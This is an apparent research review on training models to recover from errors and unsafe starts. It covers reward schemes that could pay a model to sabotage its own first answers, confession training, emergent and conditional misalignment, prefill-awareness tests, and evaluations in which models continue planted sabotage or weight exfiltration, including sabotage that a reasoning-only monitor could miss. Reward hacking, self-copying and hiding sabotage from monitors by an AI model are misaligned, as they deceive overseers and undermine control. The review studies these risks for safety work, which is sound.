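Second-attempt accuracy on mathematics rose by 23 points, but only 1.2 of those points came from better recovery, that is, from correcting more wrong first answers. Better first answers added 7.4 points, and changing fewer right answers to wrong ones added 14.4.

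Removing the bonus left first-attempt accuracy on mathematics unchanged at 60.0% and lowered second-attempt accuracy to 62.6%, so the bonus improved correction without visibly reducing first-attempt accuracy. Training on single attempts alone gave slightly better first answers (61.8%), but the difference is only nine of the 500 test problems.

### Why the bonus did no harm

On paper, SCoRe's reward looks like a strong invitation to make errors. Summed over both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11, and two right answers earn 2. At the rates the original model showed on mathematics, a right first answer would have led to an average total of −1.3, because the model so often spoiled it, and a wrong one to +1.1. (Wrong answers tend to come on harder questions, so these averages only illustrate the scale of the problem.)

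This choice never arose in training, because of how SCoRe assigns credit. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor sets how much later rewards count towards earlier steps. Kumar and colleagues set it to zero, so only its own score counted towards the first attempt, and the bonus affected only the second.

They also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with b = 1, and the model still learned not to correct itself. This wasn't a real test of the exploit, because if both attempts earned rewards as in SCoRe's second stage, the first attempt would have received more credit for two right answers (1.8) than for a wrong answer followed by a right one (1.6). With b = 10, a model that reliably keeps right answers and fixes its errors would earn more by answering wrongly first at any discount factor above 0.1.

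Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, also combine an improvement bonus with a discount factor of zero between turns, which they call crucial for stable training. Their model first checks its own answer and tries again only if it finds an error. They compared it with a model trained by reinforcement learning on single answers, and with their own version of SCoRe. The figures are the percentage of first answers that were right on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

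| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 28.7 |
| Single answers | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 | 32.0 |
| PAG | 62.2 | 35.1 |

The row for single answers matters most because reinforcement learning usually improves first answers whatever the task. First answers could therefore be better than the untrained model's but still worse than single-answer training would have made them. Here, neither way of training correction gave clearly worse first answers than training on single answers.

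Another option is to leave the first attempt out of training. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the result and revise the code. In one stage of training, the model writes a first version and then several different revisions of it, and the update covers only the revisions. First versions still improved. This is a fairly clean case of recovery training lowering the error rate through generalisation, since the model revised its own current drafts but was not trained on them directly. But writing a revision is nearly the same task as writing a first version, whereas a refusal halfway through an answer is quite unlike a safe opening.

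SCoRe's penalty on changes to the first attempt is harder to transfer. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that in small models the penalty grew uncontrollably and training collapsed, with the reward falling to zero.

### A report of sacrificed first answers

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, note that rewarding a model for correcting a flawed first answer creates an obvious exploit, because the model can make its first answer worse so that there is always something to correct. They write that the exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase", meaning the software behind their own experiments, but they don't say which run or reward produced it, or how far first-answer accuracy fell. This seems to be the only published report of a language model making its first answers worse in this way, and it concerns the correctness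 of answers, not their safety.

The Self-Disagreement method trains a model to defend right answers and give up wrong ones. The model answers a question and, in a separate context, argues against its answer. It then judges whether the counterargument's answer is correct and gives a final answer. Training used only questions that the original model got right more than 5% and at most 60% of the time, so there were many genuine errors to correct.

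The final version of the reward has several parts:

- A right first answer earns 1, and so does a right final answer.
- A correct verdict on the counterargument earns 0.4.
- Abandoning a right answer costs 0.5, and so does staying wrong when the counterargument was right.
- A right final answer earns 2 instead of 1 if the first answer and the counterargument were both wrong.

The last rule could make the exploit possible, because it rewards correcting an answer more than keeping a right one. But the reward for a right first answer offsets this, so a deliberate error can earn as much as a right first answer but not more. With a correct verdict, two right answers earn 2.4. A wrong answer that the model corrects earns 1.4 if the counterargument supplied the right answer, and 2.4 if the model found it unaided.

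Once failures count too, the tie mostly disappears. If verdicts are always correct and the counterargument is always wrong after an error, the error pays only when

c > 0.25 + 0.75k,

which is never lower than k. These totals matter more than they did in SCoRe, because Self-Disagreement trains the two answers as a single attempt and the first one receives credit for everything that follows.

### Checking for the exploit

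Abbasloo and Cheng compared first-answer accuracy between different training set-ups at matched training steps, and it did not fall in those that included the counterargument. They call this a control rather than a result, because accuracy rose in every set-up, including one that ran the exchange but rewarded only the first answer. The final averages over nine benchmarks, in percent, agree with this:

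| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 27.0 |
| First answer only | 54.1 | 37.0 |
| SCoRe | 55.3 | 32.9 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 36.9 |

Self-Disagreement produced first answers at least about as good as those from training on first answers alone. If the model had been holding back right answers, its first answers should have been worse.

The only visible gap is in the SCoRe row for Gemma, which is about four points below first-answer training. This could be a mild case of the exploit. Abbasloo and Cheng ran SCoRe with its bonus of b = 10 and "no discounting across turns", so it is unclear whether the first attempt received credit for the bonus. More ordinary explanations are that SCoRe held Gemma's first answers near the original model's for half of the training, that about 5% of those first answers were unreadable during training, and that the three training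 runs differed widely.

A second check tested for copying by measuring how often the model's final answer matched the counterargument's. The rate was 69% when training rewarded only the first answer, and 39% to 42% when it also rewarded correct verdicts. So the gains don't come from the model writing a bad answer and then adopting a better one from the counterargument.

Their comparison of seven reward schemes contains a more direct test, although they don't present it as one. One scheme halved the reward for a right first answer and added 0.3 for an unaided correction. When the verdict was also correct, the model earned more for correcting a wrong first answer unaided (2.7) than for giving two right answers (1.9). First-answer accuracy was still 70.6%, compared with 71.0% under the final reward, a difference of one question out of 327.

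The model probably didn't exploit this reward because it rarely had the chance to learn how. Even if it always kept its right answers, making an error first would have increased its reward only if it could fix the error unaided at least 65% of the time. When the first answer and the challenge were both wrong, none of the Qwen models in the paper found the right answer in more than 4.3% of cases. Those were unintended errors on questions the models found hard. To gain reward this way, a model would have to happen to make errors on questions it can already answer. This was also a single run of 150 steps, and the model might have found the exploit with longer training.

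Self-Disagreement made the Qwen model worse at correcting its errors when someone pointed them out, a drawback that first-answer accuracy doesn't measure. Across 17 challengers, when the challenger was right and the model wrong, the model ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time after training, down from 84.1%. But it kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. Abbasloo and Cheng count this as better judgement overall, which is fair given how readily the original model gave in to any challenge.

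### Paying for confessions

The same question about credit comes up when developers reward a model for admitting misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer, reporting whether it followed its instructions. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.

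Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewarding a model for confessing to an anonymous tip line on which it can turn itself in. Unlike a real offender, the model keeps whatever it gained from the misconduct and also gets a reward for admitting it.

A model can earn the confession reward without misconduct, by honestly reporting that it followed its instructions. The incentive would be distorted only if admissions scored higher on average than honest reports of good conduct. This could happen if, as Barak and colleagues argue, flagrant, intentional misconduct is especially easy to document convincingly. If the main answer received credit for the confession, training might then favour flagrant violations. Rewarding the answer and the confession separately removes that incentive, much as the discount factor of zero does in SCoRe.

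The separation doesn't rule out side effects, since one set of weights produces both the answer and the confession. Testing for them requires comparing misconduct rates with and without confession training. OpenAI mentions a control model trained the same way without confessions, but its announcement gives no misconduct rate for either model. Barak and colleagues compare how honestly the model reports bad behaviour before and after training, but not how often it behaves badly. OpenAI's headline figure of 4.4% combines the two, since it is the average share of cases in which the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess.

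In one experiment, misconduct did increase during confession training. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label each sentence with the required number regardless of its length. Its confessions meanwhile became more accurate, until it was admitting nearly every failure. The weak judge is enough to explain the cheating, because these labels raised the score for the main answer. Without misconduct rates from the control model, we can't tell whether the confessions made the cheating worse.

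Confession also differs from recovery because it comes after the model has given its answer, so even a perfectly honest confession leaves the final violation rate unchanged. OpenAI likewise describes confessions as a way to surface bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

### Which rewards license error

A reward encourages errors if it is higher for a corrected error than for a clean attempt *and* training credits the difference to the first attempt. SCoRe and PAG reward a corrected error more, but they don't credit the difference to the first attempt. The final Self-Disagreement reward is credited to the first attempt, but it is no higher for a corrected error. The same is true of an outcome reward and of the backtracking reward that Sel and colleagues used, but neither discourages errors in the first attempt once the model recovers reliably.

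The form of the bonus matters as well as its size. Tang and colleagues describe a version that gives a fixed amount whenever the second attempt scores higher than the first, however small the improvement. Their scores are continuous, so a model could earn the whole bonus by fixing a trivial flaw in its first chart. They got their best results by scoring only the final attempt.

Giving points for desirable behaviour only when the answer is correct, a common remedy for reward hacking, doesn't stop a model from making errors on purpose to correct them. *What Broke & Why* recommends this remedy after describing a run in which the model kept earning such points while its accuracy fell. But a deliberate error followed by a correction still ends in a correct answer, so it earns the points. To remove the incentive to get the first attempt wrong, the developer has to either judge that attempt only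 on its own score or reward a correct first attempt by at least as much as the correction bonus.

An improvement bonus would probably be riskier in safety training than in mathematics. In mathematics, the model gets the bonus only if it finds the right answer after a wrong one, which is often hard, whereas a short refusal can be enough to correct an unsafe start. If a model recovered from 98.7% of its own unsafe starts, as a RECAP-trained model did from planted ones, and clean starts always ended safely, any bonus above about 0.013 would give unsafe starts a higher average reward than clean ones, provided training credited the bonus to the start. None of the safety methods covered so far uses such a bonus.

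## Corrections in training data and conduct on ordinary prompts

Training on corrections might change how a model behaves even when there is nothing to correct. Several studies train models on corrected misconduct and then test them without planting any unsafe text. Some of their results are much more relevant to the entry rate than others, depending on whether the misconduct stays in the training example and which prompts the test uses.

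### Chatbots that learned to apologise

Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, worked with chatbots that are now of historical interest. These models tended to ignore criticism of an offensive remark, or to repeat the offence. Ung and colleagues collected 7,881 dialogues, each with an offensive message, a criticism of it and a civil reply, and fine-tuned two chatbots to write such replies. A classifier then judged what share of the chatbots' messages were safe, in percent:

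| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BST 2.7B, replying to criticism | 76.0 | 100 |
| DialoGPT, replying to criticism | 81.9 | 99.9 |
| BST 2.7B, ordinary chat | 98.1 | 97.9 |

The large gains in the first two rows are in recovery, since every dialogue behind them already contains the offence and the criticism. This recovery was fairly easy, as five stock apologies made up 85% of the larger model's replies. Only the last row bears on entry, and it shows no real change (two messages in a thousand), though there was little room for improvement.

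The offensive messages came from conversations in which people goaded chatbots into misbehaving. A better test of how often models start being offensive would stop those conversations just before the offensive message and have the models write the next one, both before and after training. Ung and colleagues didn't set out to make offensive messages rarer. They note that the model would keep making the same mistake even after saying it would reflect on it, because the criticism doesn't update its weights.

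The training data also included an equal share of ordinary chat, so that the model would not apologise constantly. In one version, the ordinary chat gave each speaker a short personal profile and the apology data did not. The model apparently used this superficial difference to decide when to apologise, taking a missing profile as a sign that it should. In ordinary conversation, 25% of its replies contained the word "sorry", and only 40% of those were appropriate.

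### Emergent misalignment and corrected examples

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that appears after training on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after models they had trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it.

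A developer who finds some of the bad examples before training can delete or correct them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared the two approaches. The training data were 6,849 medical questions answered with bad advice and 6,849 examples of ordinary chat. Epifano picked a fixed random subset of the bad examples and either deleted them or had another model write correct answers of similar length to replace the bad ones. He then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a very small LoRA update.

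The correction replaces the bad answer. No training example shows a bad answer followed by a correction, so this is not recovery training. The correction resembles the DAgger label for the state before a mistake. The loss covers only the answers, including the bad ones that remain, so the model still learns to imitate those.

Each trained model then answered 56 open questions 20 times, with nothing planted. These are the percentages of coherent answers that an AI judge rated as misaligned, averaged over three training runs:

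| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

This training doesn't teach the model to take back a bad start, so the misalignment rate is probably close to the entry rate on these questions. Correction lowered the misalignment rate substantially, and deletion hardly changed it. With only three runs, the size of correction's advantage over deletion is uncertain, and at 25% its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 13.2 points. The advantage also appeared in a Gemma model (5.1 points) and with bad financial advice (14.9 points).

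Repeated exposure to the remaining bad examples does not fully explain why deletion worked less well than correction, so the correct answers must do something that removing bad ones does not. Epifano kept the number of training steps the same, so a model with a smaller dataset saw each remaining example more often. With half the bad examples deleted, the model still trained on bad advice about 4,570 times, only a third less than with the full set. With a quarter of them corrected instead, it trained on bad advice more often (5,137 times) but had a lower misalignment rate (19.5% against 26.3%).

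### Does the correction have to match the error?

Epifano tried several other changes to the same quarter of the bad examples:

| Change | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Delete them | 26.8% |
| Delete them, add human answers on unrelated topics | 26.3% |
| Delete them, add correct answers to other medical questions | 23.1% |
| Delete them, add AI-written answers on unrelated topics | 21.8% |
| Correct them | 19.5% |

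The unrelated topics were home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. Good answers on other topics evidently provide much of the benefit, but not all of it. Correct answers to other medical questions did worse than corrections in the first three runs, but a second set of three runs did not resolve the difference. On unrelated topics, human answers helped much less than AI-written answers to the same questions, even though the people asking had accepted the human answers, so the style of an answer may matter as well as its correctness. Telling the AI writer to be especially careful and avoid harm added no measurable benefit.

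Rewording the bad advice without correcting it didn't reduce misalignment either. When Epifano reworded 10% of the bad examples, the misalignment rate was 29.6%, slightly above the 28.5% for the untouched data.

These results support correcting training data, but they can't show whether learning to recover makes bad answers rarer. Testing that would require a version of the dataset that keeps each bad answer in the context, masks it from the loss, and follows it with a correction. Masking a whole bad answer has the same direct effect on the loss as deleting the example. Since deletion barely changed the misalignment rate here, any large improvement would have to come from the corrections. The closest existing comparison is still Mao and colleagues' test of rewriting flawed reasoning against correcting it afterwards.

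### Repairing a model afterwards

Epifano also started from models that the full set of bad examples had already misaligned, and trained them for 107 more steps on 1,712 new examples. The misalignment rate fell from 28.5% to 14.9% with ordinary chat and to 2.4% with corrected answers to the original medical questions. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well, lowering the rate to 2.5%. The model's rate before it was trained on the bad examples was about 0.6%.

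The training loss may explain why medical answers worked better than chat. The misaligned model already predicted ordinary chat well, so its loss started low and barely changed. On correct medical answers, the loss started more than twice as high and fell. Epifano infers that the useful signal comes from places where the model is wrong, as it does in DAgger. But the corrections respond to bad advice from the dataset rather than from the trained model, so the data are not on-policy.

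*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bad data and 12 kinds of repair data in three models. It likewise found low misalignment after training on most kinds of repair data, whether or not they matched the original bad data.

Differences in answer length can make such repairs look more effective than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and further risky examples did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and further risky examples could misalign the repaired model again. Epifano's comparison is less open to this objection because the chat answers followed the length distribution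 of the corrected ones. Whether the repair would survive further training is untested.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Epifano trained another Qwen model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with 605 ordinary examples, then scored its answers to 150 new tasks from 0 to 100 for reward hacking. The trained model scored 63.5, and the base model scored 20.9.

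Deleting 151 of the demonstrations left the hacking score unchanged. Replacing the same 151 with honest answers lowered it by 21.0 points relative to deletion, about half of the increase caused by the bad training. Honest answers to other tasks worked equally well. The share of answers that scored at least 50 for hacking was 71% with the full data, 71% after deletion and 39% after replacement, compared with 12% for the base model.

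Epifano formally counts the result as unresolved because the reduction just missed a threshold set in advance (21.3 points). The result is still informative here because it measures how often a model starts the behaviour that the corrections targeted. Emergent misalignment stayed below 1.5% in every version, so results from this model can't show whether correcting hacks prevents broader misconduct.

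### Corrections that follow unsafe text

Meta's self-improving pretraining keeps unsafe prefixes in the training data. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) split web documents into a prefix and the next 128 tokens. If those 128 tokens are unsafe, a rewriter replaces them with a safe continuation, and if they are safe, it should copy them unchanged. The prefix is not rewritten, and the model learns only to continue it.

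Filtering out unsafe documents, by contrast, would leave the model with no practice at continuing unsafe text safely. Each rewrite both adds an example of recovery and removes an unsafe continuation that the model would otherwise have imitated.

Tan and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters. Training only on rewrites gave an average safety score of 86.5%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary training on the same kind of data. Their best version reached 91.1% without rewrites. The model wrote 16 continuations of each prefix, so much of the recovery data was on-policy. A judge ranked the continuations together with the original text, and DPO trained the model to prefer the best over the worst.

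The average hides large differences between tests. These are the percentages of unsafe continuations:

| Test | Ordinary training | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Web text with an unsafe prefix | 32.6 | 6.6 |
| ToxiGen | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 12.9 | 4.0 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 65.0 | 51.0 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 12.4 | 11.6 |

Unsafe continuations fell by four-fifths on prefixes like those in training, by about a fifth on unsafe requests, and hardly at all on harmless requests. The XSTest rows are more relevant to how often the model enters unsafe prefixes, because there it writes the response from the first word. In those rows, there is no sign that recovery training made unsafe starts more common, and only modest evidence that it made them rarer.

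Tan and colleagues also had a judge compare the best version's writing with the original model's. The judge preferred the best version in 73.6% of cases after ordinary prefixes and 77.7% after unsafe ones. The comparison measured coherence and general quality, so it can't replace a safety test on ordinary prefixes. It does rule out the possibility that the best version seemed safe only because it wrote nonsense. One variant, trained on its own output without a judge, scored 99.5% on safety because it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols.

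Good conduct from pretraining may not last through later training, either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models on bad advice, including one whose pretraining had made it much less misaligned before fine-tuning. All four became misaligned to a similar degree. That project didn't pretrain on corrections, so Tan and colleagues' models might hold up better, but we can't assume so from its results.

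*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* isolates the effect of more recovery data in a task unrelated to safety. It fine-tunes copies of Llama-3.1-8B on datasets in which the share of answers that go off topic and then restart ranges from 10% to 90%, then tests the models by altering their internal states to push them off topic. Models trained on more recovery examples restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

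For each trained model, the researchers reset the strength of the push so that first attempts would be about equally bad. This makes the restarts comparable, but it means the study doesn't show whether the trained models also drifted more easily. Without a push, the untrained models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Repeating those trials on the trained models would show whether they had learned to wander off topic on their own.

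### Misconduct that appears only in some contexts

A low misalignment rate on ordinary questions can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common ways of reducing emergent misalignment. All three worked on standard questions, but some misconduct returned when the prompt resembled the bad training data.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones by training GPT-4o on insecure code and ordinary chat in various proportions. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate on the same questions rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

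The cue can also be an everyday topic, such as fish. Another model was trained on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to cope with boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

The second method was to train on ordinary chat after training on the insecure code. With 10,000 chat examples, misalignment was close to zero on standard questions and 0.41% with the coding instruction, which was far less than after mixing.

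The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples so that the behaviour seems requested or acceptable. Repeating the instruction after training could bring the misconduct back, and sometimes a harmless prompt with similar wording could too. The effect was weaker when the model had written its own training answers. In one experiment with GPT-4.1, repeating the instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on the model's own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

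None of these methods used corrective data of the kind Epifano used. The added examples were ordinary chat or harmless recipes, not good answers to the prompts that had received bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues had secure code for the same requests as the insecure code, but used it only to train a control model, not to repair a misaligned one.

Corrections might do better, because they make the context a less reliable cue. In the recipe data, every fish dish was poisonous and no other dish was, so the model could learn the bad behaviour for fish alone. If some fish recipes were safe, the word "fish" would predict poison less well, though it could still predict it to some extent. After Epifano corrected a quarter of the bad examples, three-quarters of the medical questions still had bad answers, while ordinary chat had none.

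Epifano found that adding carefully written answers on unrelated topics to the training data, without deleting anything, lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 22.7% but hardly improved medical advice. We would expect broad conduct to improve more than conduct in the original context if the misconduct had become conditional on a trigger. Correcting a quarter of the medical answers improved both medical advice and broad conduct.

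Medical advice scored about 22 out of 100 before the repair training. Afterwards it scored about 75 with corrections and 60 with ordinary chat, compared with 85.5 for the base model. So corrections repaired the model's behaviour in the risky context better than chat did, though not completely.

However, bad medical advice is the narrow behaviour the model was trained on, whereas conditional misalignment is broad misconduct that returns when a cue is present. Epifano did not test for that. A direct test would put the 56 general questions in a medical setting, for example as messages from a patient, and compare the models repaired with corrections to those repaired with chat.

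## Whether tests with planted prefixes measure real recovery

Most of the recovery rates in the earlier sections come from tests in which the model being tested didn't write the unsafe prefix. Models are often worse at recovering from their own errors. This was true of the reset-token models after SFT and of the models trained on planted arithmetic and Sudoku errors.

A model can look much safer than it is if it recovers from planted prefixes more often than from its own. Suppose it starts unsafely in 10% of runs and recovers from 95% of planted prefixes. We would then expect violations in 0.5% of runs. But if it recovers from only 60% of its own unsafe prefixes, the actual rate is 4%.

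One possible explanation for the gap is that the model can tell when text isn't its own and rejects it partly for that reason. Such a model could do well on a prefilling test and still follow its own errors.

### Can models recognise planted text?

The UK AI Security Institute published a study of this question in June 2026. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, use the term prefill awareness for a model's ability to tell inserted or edited text from its own output. They measure it in three ways:

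- Explicit detection: when asked afterwards, the model answers that somebody else inserted some of its text.
- Spontaneous disavowal: the model says so without being asked.
- Resistance: the model moves away from the course that the planted text set, whether or not it mentions the text.

Harmful text would make the main test hard to interpret, because a model may reject it just for being harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings, then planted text that the model itself had written, on request, to argue for the other option.

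Claude Opus 4.5 detected the planted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never disowned text that was really its own. Detection almost disappeared when the text imitated examples of the model's normal answers:

| Where the text was planted | Detected | Detected when imitating normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| At the start of the answer | 35% | 0% |
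| In an earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

These rates also depend on how the question is worded. With the most effective prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the planted reasoning. But the test had to place that reasoning in the visible answer, between tags that the model rarely writes there, and the model relied largely on this superficial cue. Of the eight models tested, four detected almost none of the planted reasoning.

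Models disavowed replies much less often when they weren't asked about them. In a separate experiment, 14 models continued conversations, most of which included an assistant reply that another source had rewritten. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the change unprompted, and they rarely did.

### Why models resist planted text

Opus 4.5 resisted planted reasoning in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it then said the text was its own. It resisted about two-thirds of the passages it flagged as not its own and just under two-fifths of the others. This suggests some link between detecting planted text and resisting it, but the model was asked who wrote the text only after it had answered, so it could have inferred the tampering from its own change of mind.

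A rewording experiment better separates detection from resistance. When other models reworded the planted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose almost fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference.

Wang and colleagues also tried 331 more serious questions, on topics such as power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. Opus 4.5 resisted the planted reasoning in 86.8% of these cases, although its accuracy at detecting it was close to chance. When it objected openly, it criticised the question or treated the planted passage as its own mistake. It almost never attributed the passage to someone else.

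This is fairly reassuring about planted tests, because the model seems to have rejected the text for its content rather than because of who wrote it. But a model may recognise foreign text in a way that affects its behaviour without showing up in a one-word answer about authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models use one internal mechanism to adjust their predictions to foreign text and another to report it. Beliefs about authorship can matter too. Warning Opus 4.5 that some of its text might be planted raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, though the warning also told it not to let such text steer it.

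A more basic problem would remain even if models couldn't recognise planted text. In these tests, resisting a planted prefix mostly means returning to the answer the model would normally give. That works when the planted text departs from the model's habits, but a model's own unsafe prefix comes from those habits, so returning to them may not help.

Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 resisted much more often on questions where its preference was consistent. If the same holds for safety, a model will recover worst on borderline requests, where it is also most likely to start badly. The arithmetic results fit this explanation, since planted errors usually fell on steps that the model would otherwise have got right.

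Tests with planted prefixes can also be too hard. Evaluators often plant passages that are longer or more extreme than anything the model would write, and the model might correct its own smaller mistakes more easily.

### Misconduct planted in agent runs

To test agents, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights out of a company. They cut each transcript late in the run and had a model produce the next step as if the earlier steps were its own. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that step continued the misconduct.

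GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the earlier misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. Models acknowledged the misconduct less often. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%.

When asked, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier steps were not its own. It may have recognized that they were planted, but a model might also disown any misconduct, including its own. This part of the study has no control to distinguish these explanations. Such a control would require transcripts of serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had really committed, which are hard to obtain.

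The tests on harmless transcripts show why a control matters. Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost every software task, including most of those it had completed successfully itself. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy (50% is chance) of 80% on software tasks but 52% on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 scored 41% on software tasks and 74% on chats.

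Some of the apparent recognition came from a formatting artefact. When the testing software reloaded saved replies from GPT-5.2, it added tags that the evaluated model could see but a person reading the transcript could not. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing them lowered its attribution rate on chats (apparently the share it attributed to someone else) from 34% to 10%. On software tasks the rate rose by 8.5 points, a difference of only about four transcripts.

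A model could hide its misconduct from a continuation test by behaving well only when the history was planted. To do so reliably, it would have to distinguish planted misconduct from its own, which current models don't do dependably. Still, there is some reason to worry about what they do when they believe the misconduct is their own. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself outside the company once it believed it had begun one.

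### Starting misconduct and continuing it

Some evaluations of frontier models use one test for whether a model starts misconduct and another for whether it continues misconduct already under way. These evaluations come closest to measuring entry (e) and recovery (r) separately, although the continuation tests still rely on planted text.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed case of sabotage. One of the four, Sonnet 4.5, had continued about 24% of the planted misconduct in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Multiplying the two figures wouldn't give a violation rate, because the scenarios differ. Sonnet 4.5 also often refused to help with safety research, which gave it fewer chances to sabotage any.

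External testers ran both kinds of test for Anthropic's system card on Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Early versions of the model never compromised safety research unprompted. In the other test, models took over runs in which sabotage of the research had already begun. Opus 4.6 continued the sabotage in 3% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, so they recovered in 97% and 96%. Mythos Preview also continued it in some cases, and in 65% of those its output did not match its reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss such sabotage.

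Anthropic's automated audits also score misconduct on the model's own initiative separately from "full-turn prefill susceptibility", meaning concerning behaviour after an investigator has planted harmful turns in the model's voice. The two scores can move in opposite directions. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model scored better than Sonnet 4.6 on self-initiated risky behaviour but slightly worse on susceptibility to prefills. Licensed error would produce the opposite pattern, with the model starting more misconduct but better resisting misconduct already under way. The change can't be attributed to recovery training, though, because the two models differ in many other ways.

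The more rarely a model starts misconduct, the harder it is to measure how well it recovers from its own. If it starts none in 1,000 runs, evaluators have to plant misconduct for it to recover from. Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview partly addresses this by having some sessions continue real ones in which Opus 4.6 or an earlier version of Mythos Preview had acted recklessly. These errors are natural, and some come from a close relative of the model being tested. Anthropic points out that this method would make a new model look better than it should if it behaved as badly as the earlier models but in different situations.

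Recovering from somebody else's errors is also useful in itself for agents. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* (2026), a post by a research fellow working with the UK AI Security Institute, lists several ways an agent can inherit misconduct during ordinary use. It may take over from another agent, read a contaminated memory file, or continue from an automatic summary of a session that grew too long. In one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, an agent's misaligned goals persisted through several such summaries. A test with a planted prefix imitates these situations reasonably well, because in them, too, the text comes from elsewhere. The post adds that AI companies rarely report continuation tests in their risk reports.

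### Could recovery training teach recognition?

If every unsafe prefix in the training data comes from another model, a model could learn to recover when the text looks like another model wrote it, instead of when the text is unsafe. It would then score well on tests with planted prefixes but gain little protection against its own errors. Wang and colleagues did not compare models before and after recovery training, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

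Asvin G. and Lindsey provide the nearest evidence. They measured the entropy of models' next-word predictions, which is lower when a model is more confident. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. A base model showed no such difference.

They then followed OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints, through its training. The difference was essentially absent in the base model and appeared after SFT, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After DPO it extended to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning made it larger. The SFT and DPO stages did not train the model on its own current output, and the training was not intended to teach it to recognise itself. Recovery training could therefore strengthen this sensitivity by accident.

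A model could plausibly use surprise as a cue to recover. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models represent internally how unexpected the latest word was, and that changing this representation changes their entropy. Planted unsafe text will often be unexpected, whereas a model's own errors are by definition fairly likely under that model. A model that had learned to recover after a surprise would therefore miss many of its own errors. But the experiments measured confidence, not refusals, so this link to recovery is speculative.

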